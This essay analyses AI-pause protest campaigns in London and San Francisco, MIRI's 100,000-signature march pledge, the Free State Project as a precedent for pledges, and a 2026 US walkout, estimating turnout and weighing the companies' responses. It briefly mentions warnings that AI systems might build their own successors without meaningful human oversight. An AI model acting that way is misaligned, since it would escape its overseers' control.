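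PledgeBank is closer to MIRI's scheme. The British charity mySociety launched it in 2005 as a website where anyone could promise to do something if a chosen number of other people did it too. One early pledge, to give £5 a month to a new digital rights group if 1,000 people signed up, led to the founding of the Open Rights Group. In another, more than 10,000 people promised to refuse to register for a national identity card and to give £10 to a legal fund. Parliament abolished the cards in 2010, before the general public had to register, so most signers never had to refuse.

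Climate campaigners have tried a threshold as high as MIRI's. In Sweden, organisers of the Flygfritt ("flight-free") campaign sought 100,000 people who would promise not to fly in 2019, but far fewer signed. Giving up flying for a year is a larger sacrifice than spending a weekend in Washington, but people could keep the promise by staying at home.

### The Free State Project

The best test of whether people act once a large pledge takes effect is the Free State Project, which Jason Sorens proposed in 2001 when he was a doctoral student at Yale. He wanted American libertarians to move to one small state, where they would have enough votes to matter. Signers promised to move within five years of the pledge reaching 20,000 signatures, and to work for greater liberty once they got there, according to Reason's *The Free State Project Gets Halfway There*.

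The project began with a smaller threshold. *Libertarian Group Targets New Hampshire* (Pew Charitable Trusts, 2003) reported that once 5,000 people had joined, they voted on where to go, and in October 2003 New Hampshire beat nine other states, with Wyoming second. This design is sensible for a long campaign because it gave early signers a decision to make and a result to talk about.

Organisers planned to reach 20,000 signers by September 2006, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Libertarian Group Eyes State Takeover* (2003). One of them later told the Sun Journal that the date had been only a loose goal, and that signers with second thoughts could withdraw. The project passed 10,000 signers in early 2010 and announced the 20,000th on 3 February 2016, more than nine years late. Membership had roughly doubled every six years, so this pledge did grow at a roughly constant percentage rate.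 At the same rate, MIRI's pledge would need about forty years from May 2026 to reach 100,000.

Reason's *Free State Update* reports that organisers spent almost a year recruiting 1,000 "pioneers", members who agreed to move within two years, by the end of 2008, even if the main pledge failed. In early 2010 about 800 members lived in New Hampshire, but that number probably included people who had lived there all along. When the project had 9,400 members, about 450 of them had moved to the state and 250 were already residents. If the proportion was the same in 2010, about 510 of the 800 had moved. Even if all of them were pioneers, only about half of the pioneers had kept their promise more than a year after the deadline.

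Almost 2,000 people, 10 percent of the target of 20,000, had moved before the main pledge required them to, according to the Free State Project (2016). Organisers did not expect all the others to follow. In *The Great American Disconnect*, Peterson (2016) reported in March that organisers expected at least 6,000 more to move, for a total of about 8,000, or 40 percent of the target.

The five years ended in February 2021. In March 2026, project leaders put the number of movers at around 6,000, according to NHPR's *'The center of NH political thought'* (2026). The Concord Monitor gave the organisation's estimate as 6,000 to 10,000. Dividing that estimate by 20,000 gives a show-up rate of 30 to 50 percent, but the true rate is probably lower because the estimate includes people who moved after the deadline and may include some who never signed the original pledge.

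No one can be much more precise, because the project stopped keeping careful records. It used to give each arrival a "mover number", but according to *I Am a Free Stater. Are You?* by Eric Brakey, the project's director, that practice faded after 2016, and so did signing the pledge. Brakey revived the numbers in April 2026. Older counts can also mislead. The project's website once claimed more than 4,900 participants in New Hampshire, when just over 19,000 people had pledged to move. Most of those participants were probably residents who supported the project, since The Dartmouth's *Free State Project Reaches Goal* (2016) counted 2,500 such supporters in addition to the nearly 2,000 people who had moved.

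More people moved each year after the pledge took effect. About 160 a year came between the choice of New Hampshire and the 20,000th signature, and roughly 400 to 800 a year came in the decade after that signature. The pledge may have been one reason for the increase. The Concord Monitor also mentions frustration with Covid restrictions, and later arrivals had help from thousands of people already there.

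Even at the low count, the project has had considerable political influence. About 18 early movers sat in the state House of Representatives by March 2016, a month after the pledge took effect. Ten years later the Republican majority leader, Jason Osborne, was a Free Stater. At the project's 2026 forum he celebrated a programme that helps parents pay for schooling outside the public system, the repeal of a tax on interest and dividends, and the end of compulsory car inspections, though the inspection law was still before the courts. NHPR judged the project a political success, and over 100 people protested against it at the State House that same week.

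It is harder to say how much of this the movers caused. They had chosen New Hampshire partly for its libertarian leanings, and national conservative groups such as Americans for Prosperity were pushing in the same direction. But a few thousand people could plausibly have had an effect. The state House has 400 seats for about 1.4 million residents, so each seat represents only about 3,500 people, and a small number of determined activists can win several. Movers also stay in the state and can run again. The Free State Project could therefore do well even though most signers seem to have broken their promise, whereas a march that most signers skipped would have only that day's crowd to show politicians.

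### How many people would march

If N people pledge to march and a share s of them come, the crowd is N × s. To bring 100,000 pledgers to Washington, an organiser needs 100,000 ÷ s pledges.

| Show-up rate | Crowd from 100,000 pledges | Pledges needed for a crowd of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 20,000 | 500,000 |
| 50 percent | 50,000 | 200,000 |
| 80 percent | 80,000 | 125,000 |

The two Free State figures, about half of the pioneers at best and 30 to 50 percent of the main group at best, make 80 percent look too hopeful. The rate for a march should be higher because a weekend in Washington is much easier than moving house. But Free State signers could move to New Hampshire in any convenient month over five years, while a march takes place on a single day that many signers will be unable to manage. The libertarians also signed a statement of "solemn intent", while some of MIRI's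 signers may have given little thought to a form that took ten seconds. A rate between 20 and 50 percent seems a reasonable guess for planning, but it is extrapolated from a pledge to move house.

Some people would come without having pledged. PauseAI's rally at the Capitol drew more people than its early sign-ups suggested, and a march that had been in the news for weeks would attract friends, relatives and local residents. If each pledger who came brought one person who hadn't pledged, a show-up rate of 50 percent would be enough for attendance to match the number of pledges.

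The greater danger is that signers do this arithmetic themselves. They promised to join a crowd of 100,000, but MIRI will call the march when it has 100,000 pledges, some of which may not be kept. A signer who expects half the others to stay at home expects a march of 50,000. If that is below her threshold, she stays at home too, which shrinks the expected crowd and leads someone else to drop out, the reverse of Granovetter's chain. MIRI could interrupt this process by asking signers to confirm once there is a date and by publishing how many have booked their travel.

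## Repeated marches in London and San Francisco

Unlike MIRI, PauseAI UK and Stop the AI Race march with however many people will come and hope to bring more next time. Both began by protesting outside the offices of AI companies and have since taken their demands to government as well.

### From a London protest to a parliamentary letter

On Monday 30 June 2025 a few dozen people gathered outside Google DeepMind's office in London. It was the group's biggest protest so far, according to PauseAI's *The Google DeepMind Protest* (2025). The protesters did not ask for a pause that day. At the Seoul summit of 2024, Google had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary promises to test new models before deploying them and to be open about the testing, including any part that governments played in it. On 25 March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most advanced model, without a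 safety report. The protesters wanted Google to do three things:

- treat a model as deployed once the public can use it;
- publish a timeline for the safety reports on all future models;
- state, for each release, which government agencies and outside organisations are testing the model, and when.

Two months later, on 29 August, PauseAI UK published *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), an open letter to Google DeepMind's chief executive. Sixty British parliamentarians had signed it, and the list has since grown to 63. The signatories accused Google of a breach of trust and made the same three requests, word for word.

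The protest and the letter therefore belong to one campaign, but it is less clear that the protest led to the letter. Fortune (2025) had reported in early April, almost three months before the protest, that Google had released the model without the report it had promised. A week later Google published a short report that did not mention outside testers. On 28 April, according to the timeline in PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, it added that there had been outside testers but did not name them. A parliamentarian who followed the news could have objected without hearing of the protest. PauseAI attributes the signatures to volunteers emailing their MPs, and none of the six signatories it quotes mentions the protest.

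Emails to MPs can account for only part of the list. Of the 63 signatories, 14 sit in the House of Commons, 27 in the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, and 22 in the House of Lords, whose members have no constituents. PauseAI must have reached most of the 49 outside the Commons in some other way. It probably developed its complaint for the protest and reused it when approaching parliamentarians. Some of the volunteers who wrote the emails may also have come from the protest, which PauseAI could check by comparing its lists of names.

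The letter's own effect is easier to trace. Google had earlier declined to tell reporters whether any government had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro. After PauseAI showed TIME the letter before publication, a Google spokesperson told TIME that the company had shared the model with the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, but only after releasing it. The spokesperson also named three outside testers (*60 U.K. lawmakers accuse Google of breaking AI safety pledge*). That met the letter's third request, but only for this model. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) quotes a statement in which Google conceded neither of the other two requests and maintained that it was keeping its promises.

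### The marches of 2026

On Saturday 28 February 2026, PauseAI UK marched with a new partner, Pull the Plug. Frieda Lurken, who had helped to found the climate group Extinction Rebellion, and Harry Atkinson, who used to work in film as a story editor, had started Pull the Plug a few months earlier to build a popular movement. The two organisations and several smaller groups walked from OpenAI's London office past Meta and Google DeepMind to Google. They wanted the companies' chief executives to publicly support a pause. Afterwards, the marchers discussed their worries about AI in small groups.

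PauseAI UK complained that day that the government had promised to make AI safety a priority but had not even consulted on a law. On 21 November it marched to the prime minister's office in Downing Street to call for tighter regulation, according to Anews. One marcher told TASS, the Russian state news agency, that the world should ban superintelligence as it had banned the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, according to Подмосковье сегодня's *«Поставьте ИИ на паузу». У резиденции премьера Британии прошел митинг против ИИ*.

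Michaël Trazzi, a former AI researcher who went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind in 2025, organises the San Francisco marches. On 21 March 2026 he led a march from Anthropic to OpenAI and then to xAI, Elon Musk's company. Republic World's *Stop the AI Race* (2026) noted that the march came days after the White House had published a plan for national AI law that would limit the companies' liability. On 11 July a coalition of 13 groups marched from OpenAI to Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Hunter's *Hundreds protest OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google in San Francisco* (2026) shows the route in photographs.

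Trazzi called the third march at a few days' notice, for the morning of Thursday 17 September. It ended at City Hall, where the marchers asked the mayor and the Board of Supervisors to declare a local AI emergency, according to Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears*.

Other groups held the rally outside Anthropic on 19 November, the day the company's shares began trading. Speakers that morning called for a ban on recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems design and train their own successors. One of them was Sydney von Arx of the group Ban RSI, according to UA.News' *Protests against Anthropic held in the US after record IPO*, which cites a Guardian report. Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic in September, also called for a ban. Katsuyama (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco*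 that members of Stop AI, the civil disobedience group, later blocked the entrance and police arrested four of them. Stop AI had also protested there two days earlier, according to KALW's *Protestors gathered in San Francisco ahead of Anthropic's IPO this week* (2026).

### Are the marches growing?

Reporters and organisers gave very different figures for the same crowds. For the July march, Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation* cites the San Francisco Chronicle's count, while Financial Express' *'Stop AI Race'* (2026) gives a figure nearly twice as high. Malen (2026), in *Photos*, counted the crowd at the November rally at Anthropic for a local news site.

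| Protest | Organisers' figure | Other figures |
|---|---|---|
| London, 30 June 2025 | "biggest protest yet", without a number | a few dozen (Transformer) |
| London, 28 February 2026 | more than 300 (PauseAI); 500 over the whole day (Pull the Plug) | about 300 at the peak (Transformer) |
| London, 21 November 2026 | – | hundreds (Anews, Yeni Şafak); about 1,000 (TASS) |
| San Francisco, 21 March 2026 | nearly 200 (Trazzi) | dozens (Republic World) |
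| San Francisco, 11 July 2026 | about 200, expected four days before | over 200 (San Francisco Chronicle); "low hundreds" (Sloan); about 400 (Financial Express) |
| San Francisco, 17 September 2026 | – | dozens (Africanews) |
| San Francisco, 14 November 2026, for a US-China treaty | – | about 150 |
| San Francisco, 19 November 2026, Ban RSI and Stop AI | – | about three dozen by 11:00 (UA.News); more than 100 (Malen) |

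Some of these figures are compatible. Pull the Plug counted everyone who came at any point on 28 February, including people who attended only the discussion, so its total should exceed the number on the street at the busiest moment. The Guardian's reporter seems to have counted the November rally before most people arrived. The two reports of "hundreds" at Downing Street share whole sentences and probably come from one agency report, which would leave only one vague estimate and one high one.

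The London crowd grew about eightfold between June 2025 and February 2026, if a few dozen means about 40. But the first protest fell on a Monday and PauseAI held it alone, while the second was on a Saturday and had several organisers. One marcher, going by the online sign-ups, guessed that Pull the Plug had brought three people for every one from PauseAI. In that case PauseAI's share was

300 marchers ÷ 4 = 75 marchers,

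perhaps twice as many as it had managed the summer before. Since February the crowd may have stayed about the same or, if TASS was right, more than tripled. A photograph from above would settle it.

Turnout in San Francisco shows no sign of growth since July. September's low turnout means little, because few people can leave work on a Thursday morning at a few days' notice. The treaty protest of 14 November is a fairer comparison because, like July's, it was on a Saturday. It drew fewer people than even the lowest July count, although in the meantime Hugging Face had been hacked, Coxon had resigned and the salience of AI had risen sharply.

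The LessWrong commenter who wanted MIRI to lower its threshold expected each march to show people that it was fine to join the next one. The London marches give some support to that idea, but the San Francisco marches give very little. Even if 1,000 people did reach Downing Street, the crowd would have to grow a hundredfold to match the 100,000 that MIRI wants in Washington.

### Why the demand is a conditional pause

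Stop the AI Race targets chief executives because they decide what their companies train, and because each cites the others as the reason for continuing. Trazzi told the July marchers that the companies "can't stop the race, unless other people stop". Fortune (2026) reported that experts also think a company that slowed down alone would lose ground to less cautious rivals.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does best by racing, whatever the others do, even though all of them would prefer a general pause to a general race. Promises to pause would achieve little by themselves, because each company would gain by carrying on once its rivals had stopped. Somebody would have to punish any company that broke its promise.

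Executives who say they would pause if everyone else did are describing an easier problem, in which each company prefers a joint pause to a race and races only because it expects the others to. Tabarrok's conscientious townspeople are similar, since they will work on the dike if they know their neighbours will. A public promise from each company could then be most of what a pause requires, provided that each could see whether the others were keeping theirs. Nobody knows which description is right, and the answer may differ between companies. A company behind the leaders might welcome a pause less once it saw a chance to overtake them.

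The campaign wants each chief executive to promise publicly to pause, on the sole condition that the other major developers, including those in China, credibly pause too. According to Hindustan Times, companies could keep selling their existing models but would stop training larger and more capable ones, and their researchers would move to narrower applications and alignment. In exchange4media's *'Stop the AI Race'*, Trazzi says that once every company has agreed, "we can enforce this".

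### What the companies have answered

No chief executive of a major AI company is known to have made that promise. When a Bloomberg journalist asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind about a collective pause in January 2026, he replied, "I think so." PauseAI fairly calls this support in principle, but he was giving an opinion in an interview, and it doesn't commit Google to stop training if the rest of the industry does.

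Anthropic went further on 4 June 2026, when it became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios. According to an analysis published by Fudan University, the company wanted well-resourced developers in several countries to stop together under verification and was not offering to stop alone. In practice, both the United States and China would have to take part. Sloan quotes a post from the company's Anthropic Institute saying that if there were systems to verify a slowdown, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" when others at the frontier did so.

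Sloan thought that sentence matched the spirit of the marchers' demand, though it added a few clauses. The organisers replied that expecting to do something is different from committing to do it. They are right about the wording, and the post also lets Anthropic slow down instead of pausing. The verification condition is harder to dismiss, because the campaign's own demand applies only if the other companies have credibly stopped. The two sides disagree mostly about the order of events. Anthropic wants verification methods first and has promised to help develop them, while the marchers want a commitment now, which might give governments and companies a reason to develop those methods.

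In the week before the September march, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI called for government intervention to control the pace of frontier AI development, and 1,134 employees of the leading companies had already asked the US government to help develop tools to slow AI, as The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports. A chief executive can support such an appeal and keep training models until a government acts. Trazzi said at the march that the US government had refused industry leaders' request to regulate AI, and he then asked the city to regulate it.

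The September demand fits badly with the argument for a conditional pause. If San Francisco had stopped OpenAI and Anthropic from developing new models in the city, developers elsewhere could have continued, leaving the two companies with the disadvantage that the conditional wording removes. The September demand also differed from the conditional one that had led Sloan to march in July.

There is no good evidence that the marches produced any of these answers. Hassabis spoke two months before Trazzi's first march in San Francisco. Anthropic's June statement came after it, but the company based its call on what its own systems could do. Its model Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the company's code, and Anthropic warned that AI might soon build its own successors without meaningful human oversight. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had replied directly to the campaign by the July march,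 according to Financial Express.

### Checking that everyone has stopped

According to Anthropic, a working system would have to let each developer confirm that the others had stopped or slowed, and prevent anyone from secretly using the pause to get ahead. Fortune reports that people inside the companies want neutral, government-backed verification that would hold them all to the same rules at once. Some experts it cites envision an agreement like nuclear arms treaties, with inspections and limits on both sides.

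Training a frontier model takes so many specialised chips that it is hard to hide completely, so PauseAI's proposal relies on tracking chips and inspecting data centres. The conditional pause would be harder to verify than a full shutdown, because companies would still run their existing models for customers. Inspectors would have to find out whether a busy data centre was running those models or training new ones.

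One reason to address staff as well as executives is that employees would often know about hidden training, and PauseAI would reward those who reported it. The July organisers gave another reason, which is that an engineer who builds these systems and still asks for a slowdown is more convincing than a marcher with no inside knowledge. A supporter's appeal tried to answer employees' fear of being identified by suggesting that they attend only if enough colleagues did too. If ten people from one company came, observers would talk about employees attending rather than about any one of them. A group of colleagues could arrange this kind of conditional pledge, with a threshold of ten, in an afternoon.

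In September the marchers asked OpenAI and Anthropic employees to leave their jobs and press for internationally agreed limits. An employee who resigns publicly can attract attention, as Coxon did, but can no longer report what happens inside the company. Campaigners who want both publicity and inside information would need some employees to stay.

At the November rally, David Krueger, who runs Evitable, a nonprofit that warns about the risks of AI, doubted that the protest would influence Anthropic's staff at all. He thought some of them had "really drunk the Kool-Aid", IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest* reported. Anthropic's prospectus had already acknowledged that letting AI systems design their successors without supervision would be unsafe. Employees could therefore share the protesters' worry and still believe that their company was handling it well.

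### Marching with other causes

Anyone can register for these protests on an events website, and the organisers also post invitations on AI safety forums. Those forums reach a limited number of people, most of whom have never been on a march. Partner organisations bring in much of the rest of the crowd. Before the July march, an organiser warned readers of one forum that about half the marchers would come from elsewhere, such as groups that oppose data centres.

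In London, the partners drew a different crowd. The marchers Transformer's reporter asked about Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon had not been following it, though it dominated that week's AI news. Many spoke about the water and power that data centres use. An illustrator had spent six hours making a flag that accused AI of theft. Rachael Kent, an academic who had just won a class action against Apple, gave a speech about corporate power that barely mentioned AI.

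One first-time protester, who expects superintelligence to kill everyone, enjoyed the walk but felt the event was like a general left-wing protest against big technology companies. Speakers complained about monopolies and nuclear power, and there was a chant against "techbros". In the discussion afterwards, half the people at the marcher's table were worried mainly about extinction, and the final summary put extinction first in a long list of concerns. Another table gave as its point of agreement that people should be able to hide the AI button in apps like WhatsApp.

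This marcher would consider another PauseAI protest, but probably not one held jointly with a group the marcher disliked. If many PauseAI supporters felt that way, the campaign would lose some of its most committed people by joining a coalition, but its marches would still be larger. If half of PauseAI's estimated 75 marchers had stayed at home in February, more than 260 people would still have marched, over three times as many as PauseAI could have brought alone. A smaller share of them would have come to support a pause.

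A full-time PauseAI volunteer who replied to the marcher thought the trade was worthwhile because the crowd had grown and the message had suffered little. The volunteer argued that people who feel AI is taking control of their lives today can easily come to worry about losing control of it altogether. Lurken of Pull the Plug also sees no need to choose between present and future harms. But people would have to be persuaded of the argument about losing control after the march, through conversations and later events, and a crowd count can't show whether that happens.

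The message was less clear in July. The campaign had one demand, but marchers carried signs against low-quality AI content and talked about rents, layoffs and the environment. Financial Express quoted the demand in full, but its story opened with job losses in the technology sector and then described the marchers as wanting companies to restrict all new training. Hindustan Times led with a call for regulation. In March, when the crowd was smaller, Republic World had explained the conditional pause accurately in its opening lines. These are only a few articles, and their writers may simply have had different interests. Still, if legislators respond to unity as the Belgian politicians in Wouters and Walgrave's study did, a less unified message will make the marches less persuasive.

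The organisers can limit that drawback without sending anyone away. Speakers set the tone more than marchers do, so PauseAI could negotiate a larger share of the speeches before it joins the next coalition. Its British supporters have argued at length in their group chat about the word "techbro", and those who wanted to drop it seem to have won.

### The dispute over credibility

Some people who worry about advanced AI think that protest damages the cause. They have spent years persuading officials and engineers that the danger is a serious technical problem, and they fear that protests will make it look like one more angry campaign. Leicht's objection to a mass movement is one version of this concern. In another version, a critic on LessWrong argued that protesters still copy the appearance of the civil rights movement but lack whatever made it succeed, and that the public is losing patience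 with them. The critic expected many more people to start treating activists as harmful by default, but admitted that this was only an impression.

A PauseAI activist in Britain saw it differently. The activist wrote that the country has a large march most weeks and that people judge each one mainly by whether they agree with its aims. By this account, people who meet PauseAI tend to think its members are naive or suspect them of working for Elon Musk, but don't think they are wicked. The activist also expected protest to help the people who work quietly with officials, for two reasons. Politicians sometimes tell lobbyists that if an issue really mattered, there would be protests about it. And some people close to power share the worry but would lose standing if they voiced it first, so every news report about a protest makes it a little easier for them to speak.

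Personal reputation also matters, especially to researchers who may later want a job at one of the companies. Supporters of the July march told them that employers were unlikely to reject them for attending a legal protest with a police escort, and that if cautious people stayed away, only less careful voices would remain. Aleesa Carbo, a student and AI researcher who marched, told the San Francisco Chronicle that demonstrations might not achieve much alone but could lead people to contact their representatives. The tone that day would not have reassured everyone, because Trazzi led the crowd in swearing at Altman and Amodei, who were among the people he was asking for a promise.

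The letter of August 2025 is the best evidence on the general dispute over whether protest discredits a group. Two months after PauseAI's members protested outside Google DeepMind, parliamentarians from more than ten parties signed a letter that carried PauseAI's address. They included two bishops and Lord Browne, a former defence secretary. PauseAI probably could not have collected those signatures if the protest had made it disreputable. However, the signatories were only asking a company to keep a promise, and many of them might have refused to sign a call for a pause.

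## The nationwide walkout of 20 October 2026

Irreplaceable asked people across the United States to join the National Walkout to Freeze AI by leaving their classes or jobs on Tuesday 20 October and protesting close to home. The marches in London and San Francisco, by contrast, depended on people who could get to an AI company's office.

### A fixed date and many hosts

Irreplaceable had launched on 28 August. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026) lists Irreplaceable's founders as climate activists and leaders of civil rights organisations and national labour unions. By 16 October it had 22 partner groups, up from 18 two days earlier. They included Women's March, the climate group Sunrise Movement, the union National Nurses United and the consumer group Public Citizen. Stop the AI Race and Evitable were also partners, but most of the rest work mainly on causes other than AI.

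The walkout's demand was an immediate freeze on AI development until the public had a voice in how companies develop and use the technology, a share in its economic benefits, and protection from catastrophic risks. As reported, the demand included no test for when those conditions would be met and did not specify which projects companies had to stop. PauseAI's proposal, by contrast, gives numbers for the size and training of the models it would forbid. The freeze might also last more than three years if it began at once and continued until January 2030, the date by which Irreplaceable plans for binding federal rules.

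Anyone could offer to host a walkout by filling in a form on Mobilize, a website where campaigns list events and collect sign-ups. Irreplaceable also recruited paid organisers, each responsible for about a dozen large campuses, and aimed for more than 100 colleges, according to Protos. Some local groups organised their own events, including the Massachusetts AI Action Network in Boston. Preparations ran late, and four days before the walkout at least 22 sites, most of them universities, had only a note promising details soon and a shared sign-up link.

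Irreplaceable set a date before recruiting people, whereas MIRI will choose one once it has 100,000 pledges. The walkout was therefore certain to go ahead, but nobody could know its size until the day. A student who would leave class with 50 others but not with five could not be sure that 50 would come. But missing a class is a much smaller sacrifice than flying to Washington, so more people should be willing to take the chance.

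Having many sites also spreads the risk of low turnout. In Granovetter's terms, each campus is a separate crowd, and a few bold students might bring out hundreds at one university while nobody walks out at a similar one nearby. The plan resembles the LessWrong proposal for marches in many cities, but lacks that proposal's thresholds. The walkout's sites would have needed about 2,000 people each to match the 100,000 that MIRI wants.

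### How many people took part

News reports used the figure of 50 for different things. KQED reported walkouts across 50 cities and college campuses. WTXL, a Florida television station, expected more than 50 locations, while UA.News' *More than 50 US cities protest against AI development* attributes "more than 50 cities" to France 24. Fox 5 DC's *Howard University students to walk out Tuesday demanding data center development freeze* gave more than 50 campuses, based on information from Irreplaceable before the event. The other figures probably come from the same announcement. If so, they count planned sites, some of which may not have had a walkout. Even if all of them did, the total would be about half of the 100 colleges that Irreplaceable had hoped for.

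About two dozen people stood outside OpenAI's office in San Francisco. At Purchase College, part of New York's state university, the walkout drew dozens of students, according to News 12's *Students across New York join nationwide ‘AI freeze’ walkout* (2026). In Boston, students left class and protesters took their demands to the State House. Students also walked out in Fort Collins, Golden and Denver, Colorado, and at Florida A&M University. Local television covered the Boston, Colorado and Florida walkouts but didn't give crowd sizes.

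Neither Irreplaceable nor any news organisation is known to have published a credible national total. If all 50 sites went ahead and the San Francisco crowd was typical, the total was

50 sites × 24 people = 1,200 people.

San Francisco may not have been typical, since its protest was outside an office and many others were on campuses full of students. But even an average of ten people per site would give a total of 500, more than the highest count for any of the San Francisco marches. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* called the March 2026 march the largest AI safety protest in American history. The walkout therefore probably set a new record, although this would not have been apparent at any one site.

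Without a count from each site, researchers can't use the walkout as a natural experiment either.

### Local reasons for a freeze

Local speakers tied the freeze to the issues that worried them most. At Florida A&M, the organisers came from Dream Defenders, a racial justice group, and talked about AI surveillance. One student, Adriana Clanton, cited a hiring lawsuit in which, she said, AI rather than a recruiter had rejected applicants. In Boston, Matt Bach, president of the Massachusetts Teachers Association, asked for "educators, not ed-tech" (Boston 25 News, 2026). Students at Purchase College worried about entry-level coding jobs and about classmates who could no longer write a basic essay.

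The Colorado walkouts covered several of these subjects. Genevieve Morrison, who organised the one at the Colorado School of Mines in Golden, talked to Denver7 about cheating in exams, the climate and engineers who had studied for four years and then found that employers didn't want them. In Denver, John Henry Williams held his rally outside the state's Public Utilities Commission and called for a statewide moratorium and for guardrails on data centres. Fox 5 DC opened its report on Howard University by describing the whole national walkout as an effort to freeze data centre development.

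A freeze on new models would do little about some of these complaints. Students could still cheat with existing models, and employers could still screen applicants with the software they have. A freeze would do more to protect coding jobs, which better models would threaten further, and to limit data centre construction, since companies would need fewer new centres if they stopped training larger models.

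Officials could also address most of the complaints without a freeze. A state could limit AI in schools, regulate hiring software or restrict data centres, and that would satisfy many of the people who walked out. Understanding AI makes the similar point that residents who fight a data centre may lose interest in the wider questions once they win.

Some partners had earlier taken positions short of a freeze. In statements published by the AI Now Institute, Public Citizen's J.B. Branch called for "rules and accountability", and the president of National Nurses United said nurses support AI when it helps them care for patients. People in the coalition also disagree about the facts. Some opponents of the industry dismiss talk of extinction as hype, while some AI safety advocates think campaigners greatly exaggerate how much water data centres use. When an organiser from Stop the AI Race spoke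 outside OpenAI, one sign in the crowd read "Water For People, Not Data Centers".

Irreplaceable expected the complaints to vary. Its plan for 2026 is to start from people's existing anger about electricity bills, layoffs and children's use of AI, and the coalition would agree on a shared federal programme only in 2027. This makes sense if the first aim is to draw attention to AI as a political issue, because a legislator who hears from nurses, teachers and programmers in the same month learns that many kinds of voters care about it. It makes less sense as a way to win a freeze soon. Transformer reports that the climate movement holds together despite many disagreements because its members share the goal of slowing and reversing global heating. "Freeze AI" is short enough to unite the coalition in the same way, but only if the partners want a freeze and not just a place to air their own complaints.

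A walkout in Connecticut the following month shows how strongly a local complaint can motivate people. Nearly 200 students left an arts high school in New Haven after it used AI to make a poster celebrating a student named Gabriel, according to WSHU's *New Haven students walk out over AI* (2026). Gabriel, who was upset at being put into an AI image, planned the protest with fellow student Ash Emka. They had no known link to Irreplaceable, yet their walkout drew about eight times as many people as the protest outside OpenAI.

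The New Haven students knew one another and were in the same building as the people who had made the decision, but they got little. At a school assembly on the day of the walkout, staff told students to discuss the good and bad sides of AI with a neighbour. Emka felt that administrators were playing down the bad. The principal later wrote that she supported the students' right to express their opinions but would mark those who left as absent.

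### What followed

Boston's organisers said they wanted more than a one-day protest. Irreplaceable is not known to have held a second national action in the month after the walkout, and its plan includes no further walkout. After the 2028 elections, the group plans to press a new president and Congress to act within their first hundred days, and to send "hundreds of angry people" to the town halls of members who refuse.

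No governor, member of Congress or federal official is known to have responded publicly to the walkout. Irreplaceable's website quotes Senators Chris Murphy and Bernie Sanders, but both made those statements in early September. By then Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had introduced a bill to ban superintelligence and temporarily pause the development of advanced AI, so the walkout cannot have prompted it. Researchers could later check whether members of Congress with walkouts in their districts were more likely to back the bill, though the universities that hosted walkouts may be in districts where voters already favoured regulation.

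### Who pays, and the charge that the movement is manufactured

Critics call the campaigns astroturf, meaning paid campaigns that pose as spontaneous ones. Irreplaceable calls itself "people-powered" and takes donations from the public, but does not name its donors. Protos, which is hostile to Irreplaceable, reported that the organisers earned $2,000 a week each. If each organiser covered a dozen campuses, 100 campuses would need nine organisers and cost $18,000 a week.

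Protos also reported that the founder of an AI safety fellowship had said Irreplaceable originated from the Center for AI Safety. Jeremy Ornstein, who led the rally outside OpenAI, was working for both organisations. If that is right, people concerned about extinction helped to start a campaign whose message is mostly about jobs and bills. KQED's list of founders is compatible with this, because an AI safety group could have had the idea and brought in experienced climate and labour campaigners to carry it out. Irreplaceable is not known to have replied.

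Funding for online videos is better documented. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reported that the Future of Life Institute had funded 30 projects that make content about AI safety and planned to spend $100,000 a month on such work. ControlAI, a British nonprofit, pays established YouTube channels to cover the subject. One such video got 1.6 million views, while all the videos on ControlAI's own channel in 2025 and 2026 got about 8,000. A fellowship in Berkeley supported about a dozen creators for eight weeks, on condition that 60 percent of what they made dealt with AI's effects on society.

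A few rich donors fund much of the wider AI safety field. The main ones are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Jaan Tallinn, an early employee of Skype. Both invested early in Anthropic. PauseAI seeks donations too, though volunteers did much of the work on its letter to Google DeepMind.

David Sacks, President Trump's former adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of AI. Political committees allied with the industry add that the campaigners want regulation that would favour Anthropic. Trump's officials have attacked effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has many members working on AI safety. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini 2026) describes these attacks as a way to discredit public worry before it leads to laws. Some of the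 evidence for the charge is thin. *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots* (Welborn 2026) presents custom T-shirts at the San Francisco march of 17 September as suspicious, but a few dozen people can easily afford T-shirts.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and has criticised its safety practices, denies that safety advocates raise the alarm to help the companies, but he sees a real risk that many advocates are too close to the companies to propose anything that would hurt them. Ben Cumming of the Future of Life Institute points to the range of the institute's allies, from Steve Bannon to Bernie Sanders. Obsolete's *OpenAI Says It’s Not Responsible for the Leading the Future Super PAC* argues that no astroturf campaign could have got Jacob Coxon's resignation post over 100 million views in a day, because if one could, the industry would have bought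 itself a better image. That is a fair point about Coxon's post, but nothing comparable happened with the walkout.

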